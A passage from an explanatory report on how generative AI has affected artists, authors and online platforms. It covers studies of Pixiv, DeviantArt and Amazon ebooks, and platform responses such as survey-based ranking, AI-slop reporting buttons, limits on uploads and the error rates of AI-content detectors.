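| Top 1% by previous output | about −15% |
| Bottom half by previous output | about +7% |

The most prolific illustrators cut back most. Because researchers often sample successful artists, other studies may overstate the decline among illustrators as a whole. The rise among occasional posters is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues speculate that some of these posters used AI for sketches or details without posting AI images.

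#### Lost attention

Pixiv records when each user bookmarks a post, so Kim and colleagues could measure how much new attention each picture got every month. Bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, about three times the drop in uploads.

This loss is larger than the number of AI posts alone would explain. Suppose illustrators used to post 100 pictures, and after the launch they posted 90 while AI users added 25, giving AI a share of about 22%. If viewers made as many bookmarks as before and spread them evenly over the 115 new pictures, each picture would lose about 13%. For the loss to reach 30%, viewers must have bookmarked fewer illustrations in total or favoured the AI ones. It seems doubtful that they favoured the AI ones, because in the first three months after posting, AI illustrations got 63 bookmarks a month and human ones got 75.

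Some viewers may have switched from illustrations to comics. If so, the method overstates the loss, because each bookmark that moves lowers the figure for illustrations and raises the figure for comics, which it is compared with.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether artists lost more where there was more AI. Most Pixiv art is fan art, so they sorted artists by franchise, such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact. For each one they calculated

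AI invasion = monthly AI illustrations after the launch / monthly illustrations before it

An invasion score of 0.5 means that newcomers' AI posts equalled half of the franchise's earlier output. In the fitted lines, a score of 0.5 rather than 0 is associated with a further 45% fall in bookmarks per post and a further 7% fall in uploads. The evidence linking competition within a franchise to lost attention is very strong, but the evidence linking it to how much people draw is weak (p = 0.075 for uploads).

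#### Moving away from AI

Pixiv artists attach tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform" so that people can find their work. In about a fifth of cases before the launch, the 15% of illustrators most exposed to AI used tags where AI images became common. This share fell by about two percentage points afterwards, while the other 85% used such tags slightly more. Kim and colleagues interpret this as artists avoiding areas full of AI.

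Part of the change might be regression to the mean. The exposed group is people who happened to use these tags a lot before the launch, so their use would tend to fall back towards the average anyway, while everyone else's rose. A second response is less open to this objection. Illustrators in franchises with a lot of AI-generated images started drawing for more franchises, so a Pokémon artist might add some Naruto. Kim and colleagues see this as a hedge, since AI users are less likely to flood all of an artist's subjects at once.

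The analysis stops in March 2023, because Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed its AI filters that May. It covers six months of competition from an early generator that today's generators have surpassed. Comics were a good comparison group in 2022 because AI couldn't keep a character consistent, but researchers could not assume that limitation now.

### DeviantArt and the case for copyright worries

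On 11 November 2022 the art site DeviantArt introduced its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default made every artwork on the site available for AI training. It reversed the default after two days, but many artists had already announced they were leaving.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed 6,835 artists whose work DeviantArt had featured in its daily selection. Among those who didn't use AI, digital artists posted 21% less than people who make physical crafts such as jewellery and dolls. About 11% of the artists in the wider sample adopted AI, and the established artists among them posted 55% to 60% more.

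Lin then looked at 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram. The digital artists did not post less there, so they were apparently making as much art as before but sharing less of it on DeviantArt.

The quality of what artists posted on DeviantArt didn't change either. Pieces they posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram had always got more likes and comments on Instagram than pieces they posted only there, presumably because they shared their best work more widely. This gap should have narrowed if they had started keeping their best work off DeviantArt, but it didn't.

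Lin attributes the fall to worries about copyright. The Instagram result counts against the idea that AI discouraged these artists from working at all, but it doesn't rule out competition as a cause. A site with a built-in generator will attract AI pictures, and an artist might give up on the more crowded site first. Lin found no evidence that AI art drew attention away from human art on DeviantArt, whereas Kim and colleagues found a large loss on Pixiv.

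Worry about training alone doesn't quite explain the artists' reaction either, since a company can also collect pictures from public Instagram accounts. Artists were probably angry at DeviantArt in particular. A study by Huang, Fu and Ghose, which Lin summarises, supports this. It found that artists on LOFTER, another art site, posted 40% to 50% less after the site introduced a generator, and they did not come back when the site removed it.

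Lin's sample is mostly successful artists, who also cut back more than average on Pixiv. But even Pixiv's top 1% cut uploads by only about 15%, and they were responding to NovelAI, a generator made by an outside company. The extra fall on DeviantArt may be roughly how much more artists cut back when their own platform offends them.

### Books on Amazon

The number of new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel studied this increase in a paper that has changed a lot between versions. The latest version is *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026). The May 2026 version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, describes the methods in detail.

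Researchers drew a random sample of about 331,000 ebooks and checked the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 of them with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It found almost no AI text in books from before ChatGPT, which suggests few false alarms. The share of new books containing AI text reached 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. The share was highest in travel and computing, and lowest in comics and graphic novels.

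Reimers and Waldfogel measured each book's use by how many people had rated it, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Compared with other books from the same category and month, those with AI text got 61% fewer ratings, and their average score was about 0.2 stars lower. Both gaps narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

Books with AI text are read less mostly because of which authors use AI. More than 40% of books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by returning authors. Among returning authors, those with more successful earlier books used AI less. But AI also seems to hurt the books themselves. In 2023, an author's books with AI text got about 35% fewer ratings than the same author's other books.

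Average use per new book fell after 2022, but the number of moderately popular books rose. Suppose a category used to get 1,000 new books a month, 10% of which found a modest readership, and now gets 3,000, 6% of which do. The average book does worse, but the number with a modest readership rises from 100 to 180. On Amazon, AI brought a detectable improvement of this kind only outside the 200 most used new books in each category and month.

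#### How much readers gained

Successive versions of the paper give very different figures for the gain in consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay.

| Version | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | A quarter to a half, in the long run |
| May 2026 revision | 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025 |
| Latest revision | "only modestly" |

The January figure compared the market before and after language models and did not use AI detection. The May revision compared all new books in a year with those that had no AI text. This method is better, so the May figure supersedes the January one.

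*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the American economics institute that circulates the paper, separates the effects of quality and quantity. It calculates that readers would have lost 13% if average use had fallen as it did but the number of books had stayed the same. With the extra books, readers gained about 5% instead.

The positive sign of these gains follows partly from the formula. In its simplest form, a reader's surplus is proportional to

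ln(1 + e^δ₁ + e^δ₂ + … + e^δₙ)

where δ is the appeal of each book. Since e^δ is always above zero, adding any book increases the total, however bad the book is. The version in the paper also allows for books being close substitutes, but another book still can't do harm. Readers in this model never waste an evening on a dull book or give up looking for a good one. If clutter bothers real readers at all, the true gain is smaller than 7% and could be a loss.

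The result also depends on how similar Reimers and Waldfogel assumed books to be. The gain for 2025 fell to 3.2% when they assumed closer substitutes and rose to 9.8% when they assumed more distant ones.

#### Authors who were already publishing

To see whether newcomers drove out established authors, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books released in eight smaller categories since 2008, including fantasy, economics and sports biography. They followed authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022, allowing for the usual decline in output over a career. Releases by these authors were steady until mid-2023 and rose above that level from 2024.

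The May version concludes that AI "has not displaced" established authors. The latest version reports that these authors have increased their releases while their output without AI has stayed stable, so AI books account for the increase.

### Stable output, lower income

Authors may keep writing while earning less, at least for a while. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the full text of 14,419 genre novels for AI writing and matched each book to daily sales records from a major publisher's data. The novels, nearly all self-published, came out between January 2023 and March 2026. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles and 11.3% of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, they had about a fifth of sales.

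In the study's most striking comparison, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This exaggerates the effect of AI. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so every book was new in the first quarter, and most were one to three years old by the end. Novels usually sell best when new, so revenue per selling book would probably have fallen even if nobody had used AI.

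A second comparison avoids this problem by counting only pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales. Among books with no AI text that sold at least one copy, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where it rose by 35%. This was also the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common. Human-written books had a smaller lead over AI books in genres where more titles were on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which lets subscribers try an unknown book without paying extra.

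AI books entered every group of genres, so the study has no AI-free comparison group like the markets on the stock image site where AI was barred. Other changes between 2023 and 2025, such as weaker demand for romance, could also have lowered revenue. Still, the pattern across genres is what one would expect if AI books were taking sales from human ones. It is also consistent with the stable output that Reimers and Waldfogel found, because writers may not yet know that their next novel will earn less, or may write it anyway.

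A few AI-assisted novels have also done very well. The best-selling one with substantial AI text took in $643,000 from about 80,000 sales. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the top 200 books in a month are no more widely read than they used to be, which is compatible with some AI books succeeding.

### Why the studies disagree

The four main studies are easier to reconcile after separating the outcomes they measure.

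| Study | Average quality | Quality of what people consume | Variety | Human output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and Lam, stock images | Rose | Images sold improved slightly | Rose, but AI images cluster | Fell 15% to 20% |
| Kim and colleagues, Pixiv | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured for the whole site | Fell 10% to 11% |
| Lin, DeviantArt | No change in human artists' posts | Not measured | Not measured | Fell 21% there, but not on Instagram |
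| Reimers and Waldfogel, Amazon | Fell | More modestly used books, no gain at the top | Not measured | Stable |

Even within a column, "quality" means different things. On the stock site it means resemblance to images that used to sell, on DeviantArt it means likes on another platform, and on Amazon it means the number of people who rated a book. The latest version of the Amazon paper replaces "quality" with "usage" in its title, which is more accurate because a careful book on a narrow subject may have few readers.

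The studies seem to conflict on human output partly because their methods differ. All three image studies estimate how far human artists fell behind a comparison group. Reimers and Waldfogel had no comparison group and observed only that established authors' output without AI held steady. If that output would otherwise have grown by 10%, AI could have prevented that growth and the trend would still look flat.

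Books also differ from pictures in how they are made and bought. A novel may take a year or more to write, so an author who became discouraged in 2024 could still have published a book in 2025. Readers follow authors and series from one book to the next, while someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball rarely cares who took it. Established writers have also taken up AI more readily than Pixiv's illustrators, so some of the many AI-generated books are theirs.

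Another reason average quality held up on the stock site but fell on Amazon is that the stock site puts more barriers between producers and their audience. There, people and software check every submission and reject images that are technically poor or too similar to others. Sellers who lie about using AI lose their accounts. Buyers search for something specific, can filter by AI label, and use up part of a paid allowance on each image they choose. Most bad AI images are therefore rejected, and the rest earn nothing unless somebody wants them. Amazon has no comparable check on quality. It limits how many books an author can upload in a day and requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to it, but doesn't tell readers.

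But the checks did not protect human artists. Human output fell by at least as much on the stock site, which had reviewers and labels, as on Pixiv, where anyone could post. Reviewing removes poor AI images but leaves the good ones, which are the ones that compete with photographers.

A feed like TikTok's protects quality less than any of these platforms do. Viewers don't pay per item or search for most of what they see, and a video can get another thousand impressions by holding people's attention for a few seconds. The improvement on the stock site is therefore a poor guide to what will happen on video feeds. Pixiv is a closer comparison, since it is free and its artists depend on attention, which fell about three times as much as output. If the same happens on video feeds, counting the people who still upload handmade videos will miss most of the damage, at least until those people quit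 because they run out of money or patience.

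## Changing what the recommender optimises

A platform can change what its ranking rewards without knowing whether AI made a post. It can train the recommender on users' survey answers as well as their behaviour, distribute exposure differently, or limit how many free test audiences each producer gets. The evidence is strongest for surveys. In Meta's tests, ranking partly by predicted survey answers reduced the number of posts that people reported or rejected and slightly increased use of the platform. But the tests measured only users' reactions, so they don't show whether content tuned to the recommender would lose its advantage once producers had adapted.

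### How a few answers can rank every video

Few users answer surveys and most videos never get an answer, so a platform trains a model to predict how each user would answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how Facebook does this for short videos. Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from one to five. Facebook gets thousands of answers a day and reweights them, because people who answer surveys differ from people who don't.

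Facebook then trains a small model on the answers. Its inputs include predictions the main recommender has already made, such as how likely this user is to like the video. Suppose people who seem likely to reply to a post but unlikely to share it usually say afterwards that it didn't interest them. The model can learn this pattern and lower the score of the insult about knives in dishwashers before anyone has rated it.

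Only 48.3% of the videos that Facebook's earlier rule of thumb classified as matching a user's interests actually did. The figure for the survey model is 63.2%, so more than a third of the matches it predicts are still wrong.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe a similar system on a large, unnamed platform. All of them work at Meta. Their survey asks how likely people are to come back for more posts like the one they have just seen. A model trained on the answers predicts the probability p of a positive one, and the recommender adjusts its usual score:

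- if p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed boost, α
- if p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, it leaves the score alone.

In the invented example of the knife video and the insult, the insult scored 0.54 and the knife video 0.50. If p is 0.80 for the knife video and 0.30 for the insult, with α = 0.03 and β = 0.5, the knife video's score rises to 0.53 and the insult's falls to 0.50, so the knife video ranks first.

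The demotions are often mistaken. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost, but set the lower threshold so that only about 60% of demoted videos would deserve the demotion. Leaving neutral answers aside, roughly four in ten demoted videos are therefore ones the user would have wanted more of.

### What the tests found

Bakhshi and colleagues tested the new ranking on live users for 14 days.

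| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% |
| Like rate | +0.17% |
| Skip rate | −0.19% |
| Reported content | −1.4% |
| Negative feedback | −1.5% |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% |

The paper gives these changes in percentage points, but the number of sessions isn't a percentage, so they are probably relative changes. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, 0.03% is about one extra visit a year. The fall in complaints is larger, but some of it may come from the earlier negative feedback included in the model's inputs rather than from the survey.

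The small effect on visits is surprising because the survey seemed to predict them so well. Adding a user's answer to a model that predicted whether they would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. One video seems unlikely to matter so much. People who love an app probably say they will come back whatever they have just watched, so the answer depends on the user as well as the video, and the recommender can change only the video.

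The Facebook test covered more than 10 million users and had much larger effects. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. A model trained to predict ratings would be expected to improve them. Meta also reports that more users kept coming back, but gives no figure and doesn't say how long the test lasted. Yet when Bakhshi and colleagues tried Facebook's question about interests, the answers did not significantly improve their predictions of who would return. Evidently, an answer can be useful for ranking even if it does little to help predict a person's behaviour.

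Neither test's results include the effect on generated videos. If people dislike these videos as much as general opinion surveys suggest, survey-based ranking should reduce their reach, but it would also promote any that people enjoy.

### A feed ranked entirely by what people say

Both Meta systems make small adjustments to a ranking that still depends mostly on engagement. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked at what a feed would contain if users' stated preferences decided the order. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like these.

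Overall, people slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement-ranked tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side.

Milli and colleagues then built a new feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest, out of about 20. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement-ranked feed. However, nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

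Nobody used the new feed, so the study can't show whether people would have spent less time on Twitter. The feed also drew on a very small pool of posts, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A platform with millions of posts might find polite posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

A generative producer could adapt to such a feed by flattering each reader's political side, which takes almost no effort. El and Zou's models became more populist after training on simulated voters' stated preferences rather than clicks. Ranking by stated preferences should reduce content that people regret seeing, but it gives producers little reason to be accurate when readers can't check their claims.

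### Asking viewers about slop

Several platforms now ask about AI content directly. On 17 March 2026, YouTube began showing some viewers the question "Does this feel like AI slop?", according to Daily Dot's *YouTube's new prompt asking "does this feel like AI slop?" raises questions* (2026). The five answers range from "not at all" to "extremely". In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reports concerns about the accuracy of viewers' judgements. YouTube hasn't said how much weight the ratings will carry, or whether enough bad ones will reduce a video's reach.

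The question's wording matters because it affects what producers change. If viewers are asked whether a video feels like AI slop, a producer with bad ratings can make better videos or just make them look less like AI. A video of a convincing fake doctor selling supplements might do well on this question. Asking whether the video was worth watching would at least not reward producers for hiding their use of AI.

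Human creators can also fail the test. Constantin reports that YouTube's algorithm now favours presenters who appear on camera, which hurts people who have spent years making videos without showing their faces. Getting a face on camera is not very hard, either. The Next Web describes a network of YouTube channels that used paid actors, drew a real audience and got more engagement than the channels of The Washington Post and The New Yorker. YouTube eventually removed the network for spam and deceptive practices.

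LinkedIn added a "seems like AI slop" button in July 2026. According to Social Media Today, LinkedIn defines slop as posts that look polished but contain no experience, perspective or insight, and it doesn't object to people using AI to improve their wording. A report mainly affects the feed of the person who makes it. LinkedIn shows a post to fewer people overall only if many people report it, and it notifies authors who receive a lot of reports.

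Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* that more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks. That is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, though many rarely visit. LinkedIn also announced that views of AI slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks, but TechSpot points out that this figure covers only posts LinkedIn had already classified as slop.

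Suppose slop gets 1,000 views a day and LinkedIn's software recognises the posts behind 800 of them. If producers reword some posts so the software misses them, recognised views could fall by 40%, to 480, while the total stayed at 1,000. LinkedIn's figure could also reflect a real improvement. To check, the company could ask a random sample of users to rate the posts they saw before and after the change, including posts the software had not flagged.

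The notifications should help a well-meaning author who has relied too heavily on a chatbot. They are also useful training data for a producer of AI-generated content, because they show which of its posts were detected.

Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, lets users reduce the AI content in their feeds, though EMARKETER notes that the setting does not eliminate it. Controls like this help the people who use them but have little effect on what producers earn. If 5% of users turned on a filter that removed 80% of AI images, producers of those images would lose 4% of their audience, and less if those users seldom clicked on such images. A filter would affect producers more if the platform turned it on by default, or if the recommender used people's choices to rank posts for everyone else.

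### Making a signal harder to fake than to earn

A new ranking signal improves content only if producers find it harder to fake than to earn, and the improvement depends on how much harder. In the small model of a contest for one slot, the winning post had 3.2 units of quality and 28.5 of tricks when tricks were easy (k = 9). If a new signal made tricks hard enough that k fell to 0.1, the winning post would have 9.5 units of quality and only about 1 of tricks for the same prize.

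Likes and views are easy to fake because a producer can choose when to send the bots. Rogelberg describes how, after the link-sharing site Digg relaunched in a test version, spammers noticed that its links still carried weight with Google, and automated accounts arrived within hours. Digg closed its app in March 2026 and laid off staff.

Random surveys are harder to fake than likes because the platform decides whom to ask. If it surveys one viewing in 1,000, a producer with 300 bots can give a video 300 likes at once but should expect only 0.3 survey answers. Getting ten answers would take about 10,000 fake viewings. Each answer counts for more than a like, but the model learns from answers about all videos, so ten false answers would hardly change the model.

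The survey model's weak point is that it uses predicted engagement as an input. A producer doesn't have to fake survey answers if bots can imitate the behaviour that usually goes with good ones, such as watching to the end and sharing. Real users would keep reporting that they disliked the videos, and the model would eventually stop treating that behaviour as a sign of good answers, but the producer would profit until then. A platform can shorten that period by surveying more people about videos that are spreading unusually fast.

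Report buttons have the opposite problem, since anyone can press one at any time. A producer could use a few hundred accounts to report a rival's posts. LinkedIn says it has safeguards against this and considers many signals together. It is also expanding account verification, which would make both fake complaints and fake praise harder to produce.

The condition also depends on how hard it is to earn the signal honestly. A platform can make this easier by telling creators what viewers valued in their videos. A beginner who learns that people loved the restored knife but found the introduction tedious can improve the next video without tricks.

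### Showing only the best item or spreading exposure

Even a platform that could measure quality perfectly would have to decide how much exposure to give the second-best item. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) analyses how this choice affects what producers make. In its model, several identical producers each make one item, and a producer earns 1 when the recommender shows its item to a user. As in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, an item of quality q costs q^β to make, but here β can also be below 1. With β = 0.5, doubling quality raises the cost by only 41%.

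The table compares two rules for three producers, with values calculated from the paper's formulas. One rule always shows the best item, and the other picks at random from all items except the worst.

| Cost curve | Rule | Average quality users see | Average quality of everything made |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | Best only | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.5 | All but the worst | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| β = 1 | Best only | 0.60 | 0.33 |
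| β = 1 | All but the worst | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| β = 2 | Best only | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| β = 2 | All but the worst | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Golrezaei and colleagues prove that showing only the best item gives users the highest quality for every β above zero. The shape of the cost curve matters only for the average quality of everything made, which is highest when the recommender chooses among all but the worst items if β is above 1, and when it shows only the best if β is below 1.

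Under both rules, competing producers together spend an average of 1, which is the whole reward. The rules differ in how evenly producers spread that spending. When only the best item earns anything, producers sometimes invest heavily but often invest little, and users see the result of the largest investment. But when each extra unit of quality takes more spending than the last, a fixed amount of spending produces more total quality if producers spread it evenly.

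The conflict grows with the number of producers. With ten producers and β = 2, showing only the best item gives users an average quality of 0.69, compared with 0.32 under the other rule, but the average quality of everything made is 0.18 rather than 0.31. A platform that cares about both averages should favour the best item, give equal exposure to those in the middle and give none to the worst. The average quality of everything made probably matters more on a site where people search or browse than on TikTok's main feed.

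These results depend on each producer making one item. Suppose ten people post one video each and a generative producer posts 990 passable variants. If the recommender chooses at random among all but the worst videos, the variants get about 99% of exposure. If it shows only the best video, the producer has 990 chances to make that video, but at most one variant gets any exposure. Posting many variants would then serve users, provided the recommender measures quality accurately. If it measures quality by engagement, the top video may just be the variant that uses the most effective tricks to get engagement.

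To spread exposure safely, a platform would have to divide it among producers rather than items, and prevent any one producer from posing as many different ones.

### When creators build on each other's work

Creators who use AI can also benefit from their rivals' efforts, because models learn from or look up other people's content. For this situation, Ohayon and colleagues propose a payment rule in which the platform sets each creator's share in advance. The creator earns that share multiplied by the quality of their own work, so a rival's improvement can no longer take away the creator's audience.

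For example, suppose two creators each have a share of 0.5. The quality of each one's work is their effort multiplied by

0.4 + 0.4 × (the other's effort)

and effort x costs 0.25x². If one makes nothing, the other chooses an effort of 0.4 and produces quality of 0.16. If both work, each chooses an effort of 0.67 and produces quality of 0.44. Each creator's work makes the other's effort more worthwhile, and neither has a reason to hold back for fear of helping a competitor.

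Ohayon and colleagues prove that any such set of shares, unlike winner-take-all or proportional sharing, guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and that one equilibrium is at least as good for every creator as any other. But finding the best shares, or even approximately the best, is computationally hard unless the benefits between creators follow a fairly simple pattern. The platform also needs to know who benefits from whose work.

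Fixed shares seem a poor fit for an open platform. A newcomer with a small share couldn't reach a million people with a first upload, however good it was. A generative producer would try to register many accounts and collect a share for each. The model's measure of social benefit wouldn't reflect this problem, because it adds up the quality of everything made, so a thousand copies of a good video count as a thousand good videos. The shares can also add up to less than 1, and Ohayon and colleagues suggest that a platform could fill the remaining attention with AI-generated content, which seems at odds with encouraging human creators.

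### Limiting first audiences

Producers who publish in bulk depend on free trials, so a platform could limit how many they get. In the earlier example, a human-made video costs $200 and has a 2% chance of becoming a hit, while a generated one costs $1 and has a 0.1% chance. Suppose a hit earns $12,000.

| | Human-made | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income per video | $240 | $12 |
| Expected profit with free trials | $40 | $11 |
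| Expected profit if each trial costs $20 | $20 | −$9 |

A $20 charge halves the human creator's profit and makes the generated videos unprofitable, because it matters most to producers who need many attempts. Platforms are unlikely to impose a charge, and it would drive away people who post for fun. An upload limit works similarly. If each account gets five trials a day, a producer who wants to test 1,000 variants daily needs 200 accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how expensive the platform can make accounts, and Doublespeed already sells access to thousands of them.

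A platform could make trials harder to exploit by giving more of them to accounts whose earlier videos viewers rated well. A producer of AI-generated videos would respond by posting pleasant videos for a few months, which would be good for users, and then switching to videos promoting supplements. It might also buy old accounts. The platform would therefore need to withdraw the extra trials as soon as ratings fell.

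This hurts honest newcomers, who have no history and whose early videos are often bad. The harm depends partly on whether the platform gives them fewer trials or smaller ones. Suppose a video spreads further if at least 5% of its trial audience shares it, and each viewer has a 6% chance of sharing a good video and a 3% chance of sharing a mediocre one.

| Size of trial audience | Good video passes | Mediocre video passes |
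|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 4% |
| 50 | 58% | 19% |

Smaller trials reject more good newcomers and let through more mediocre videos, because luck plays a larger part. They also favour producers who make many attempts. A platform that wants to save impressions would do better to give each new account a few full-size trials.

LinkedIn may keep low-quality posts from spreading far beyond the author's own network, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. This is gentler than removing a post, since the author's contacts can still see it. But if LinkedIn misjudged a post, a newcomer with 20 contacts would have almost no audience left, while someone with 5,000 would hardly notice.

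A recommender could also treat near-identical uploads as one item and give them a single trial. Spotify has gone further, removing 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in a year, Rogelberg reports. A single-trial rule would make it much harder to test twenty openings to the same video, so producers would have to make their variants more different. Users would benefit if that meant new ideas, but not if producers only changed the presenter's face and reworded the script, as Harry Chang did with the Rosabella advertisement.

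Strict rules on duplicates would also catch people who perform the same song, join the same joke or explain the same way to remove rust. A platform that compares only pictures and sound will miss reworded copies, while one that compares ideas will punish ordinary imitation. The platform also has to decide who was first, or a large account that copies a beginner's video might get the trial while the original is treated as the duplicate.

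### What the platform stands to lose

Platforms have good reasons to keep optimising for engagement. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that, in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spent more time on the platform than people with chronological feeds, and were more likely to keep using it in the long run.

Adding better signals to an engagement ranking may reduce clicks in the short run but make up for the loss by keeping more users. GPP's *What does focusing on engagement mean for the platforms* quotes Cunningham's observation that content quality has no correlation with engagement, or a negative one, yet showing people less low-quality content makes them more likely to keep using a platform. Suppose a change cuts viewing time per user by 1% but means that 0.1% more users stay each month. Total monthly viewing time would recover after about ten months,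 but a two-week test would show only the loss.

Meta's two tests showed no such loss, as engagement rose and complaints fell. But companies are more likely to launch and publicise changes that improve their figures, so published tests probably understate the losses from using surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the use of surveys as ranking signals is "far from pervasive", which would be strange if every platform could make these gains without losing anything.

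Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, observes that platforms encourage people to use AI even as they try to limit the resulting content. LinkedIn had offered a tool that rewrote users' posts with AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports that when LinkedIn introduced the slop button, it replaced that tool with one that only proofreads.

Even a platform that wanted to fix the problem would have trouble measuring its success, because its usual experiments don't show how producers would respond. In an ordinary test, some users get the new ranking and the rest keep the old one, but both groups see videos from the same producers. If the new ranking covers 1% of users, a producer who ignores it loses very little, so almost no producers change what they make. If some did improve their videos, both groups would benefit, and comparing the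 groups wouldn't reveal the improvement. The test would also miss any new tricks that producers might learn once the ranking applied to everyone.

A platform could better measure how creators adapt to a new ranking by using it across a whole language or country for several months. Icelandic creators, for example, have mostly Icelandic viewers, so a change across Iceland would give them good reason to adapt. The platform could then compare what they made, and how people rated it, with the same data from similar countries that kept the old ranking.

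## Detecting, demoting and paying for content

Platforms can also refuse to recommend or pay for AI-generated content. Either way, someone must decide which producers to penalise. Mistakes hurt human creators more than generative producers, who can replace a rejected video for a dollar. One proposed scheme removes the need for detection by paying a bonus for content that AI undersupplies, but it seems profitable only for platforms that keep an unusually large share of revenue.

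### What platforms exclude

In July 2026 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short videos. PPC Land dates the announcement to 31 July. In *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*, Snap admits that "no detection system is perfect", but it gives no error rate and doesn't say how many videos the rule affects.

A generated video with a human narrator isn't "wholly" AI-generated, so on a literal reading Snap could still recommend it. Snap says that videos edited with its own AI tools remain eligible for recommendation and will carry a notice about the use of AI. It doesn't mention other companies' tools.

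YouTube allows AI-generated videos, but Constantin reports that in January 2026 it removed 16 AI slop channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. The slop channels that Kapwing found among YouTube's leading channels had about 13 times as many views as those 16. Losing a channel hurts a producer much more than losing a video, because the producer also loses the subscribers. But someone with a working production process can start another channel the same day.

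Spotify's mass removal of tracks targeted bulk uploads and duplicates. Such a policy could remove thousands of near-identical tracks that a person recorded by hand but leave up a single song that a musician made with AI. Deezer, by contrast, excludes AI tracks from its recommendations however few a producer uploads.

### Why an accurate detector flags so many people

Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time, about both generated and human-made videos, and it checks 10,000 uploads.

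| Generated share of uploads | Generated videos flagged | Human-made videos flagged | Human-made share of flagged videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 35% | 3,325 | 325 | 9% |
| 57% | 5,415 | 215 | 4% |

When few uploads are AI-generated, most of the videos a detector flags were made by people, because people made nearly everything it checked. The first and last rows roughly match the slop shares that Kapwing found on TikTok's hashtag pages for fitness and children's videos, so the same detector could work well on children's videos and be nearly useless on fitness videos.

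Some detectors are much worse than this. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) tested a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 images, half of them AI-generated. The model agreed with the existing labels 78.3% of the time. It missed about a third of the AI images (16.5% of all the images) and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others (5.2% of all the images). Pangram's very low rate of false alarms on older Amazon books suggests that specialised detectors can do better.

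Platforms can't rely on human reviewers to correct detection mistakes. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people on average do no better than chance at telling AI-generated content from human work. They do best with voices and worst with text. A creator who appeals would probably do better to send the platform raw footage than to ask someone to look at the video again.

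Advertised accuracy can also be misleading. OpenAI said its 2019 detector for GPT-2 text was 95% accurate, but later evaluations found much lower rates, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people, as the study's focus on autistic writing suggests.

If errors were independent, a platform could avoid most of them by waiting for several flags before penalising a channel. If it required the 95% detector to flag at least three of ten videos, it would penalise only about 1% of human creators but almost all channels of generated videos. But someone whose ordinary style looks like AI will keep getting flagged, however many videos the platform checks.

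YouTube creators who never show their faces may be in this position. According to Constantin, some of them told reporters that YouTube's crackdown penalises videos they make entirely by hand. Their complaints don't establish how many channels have lost viewers, or whether the cause was a detector, the ranking or more competition. Narration over stock footage is easy to generate, so not showing a face is probably a useful clue that a channel relies on AI, though using that clue is unfair to channels that don't.

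#### When a less accurate detector is better

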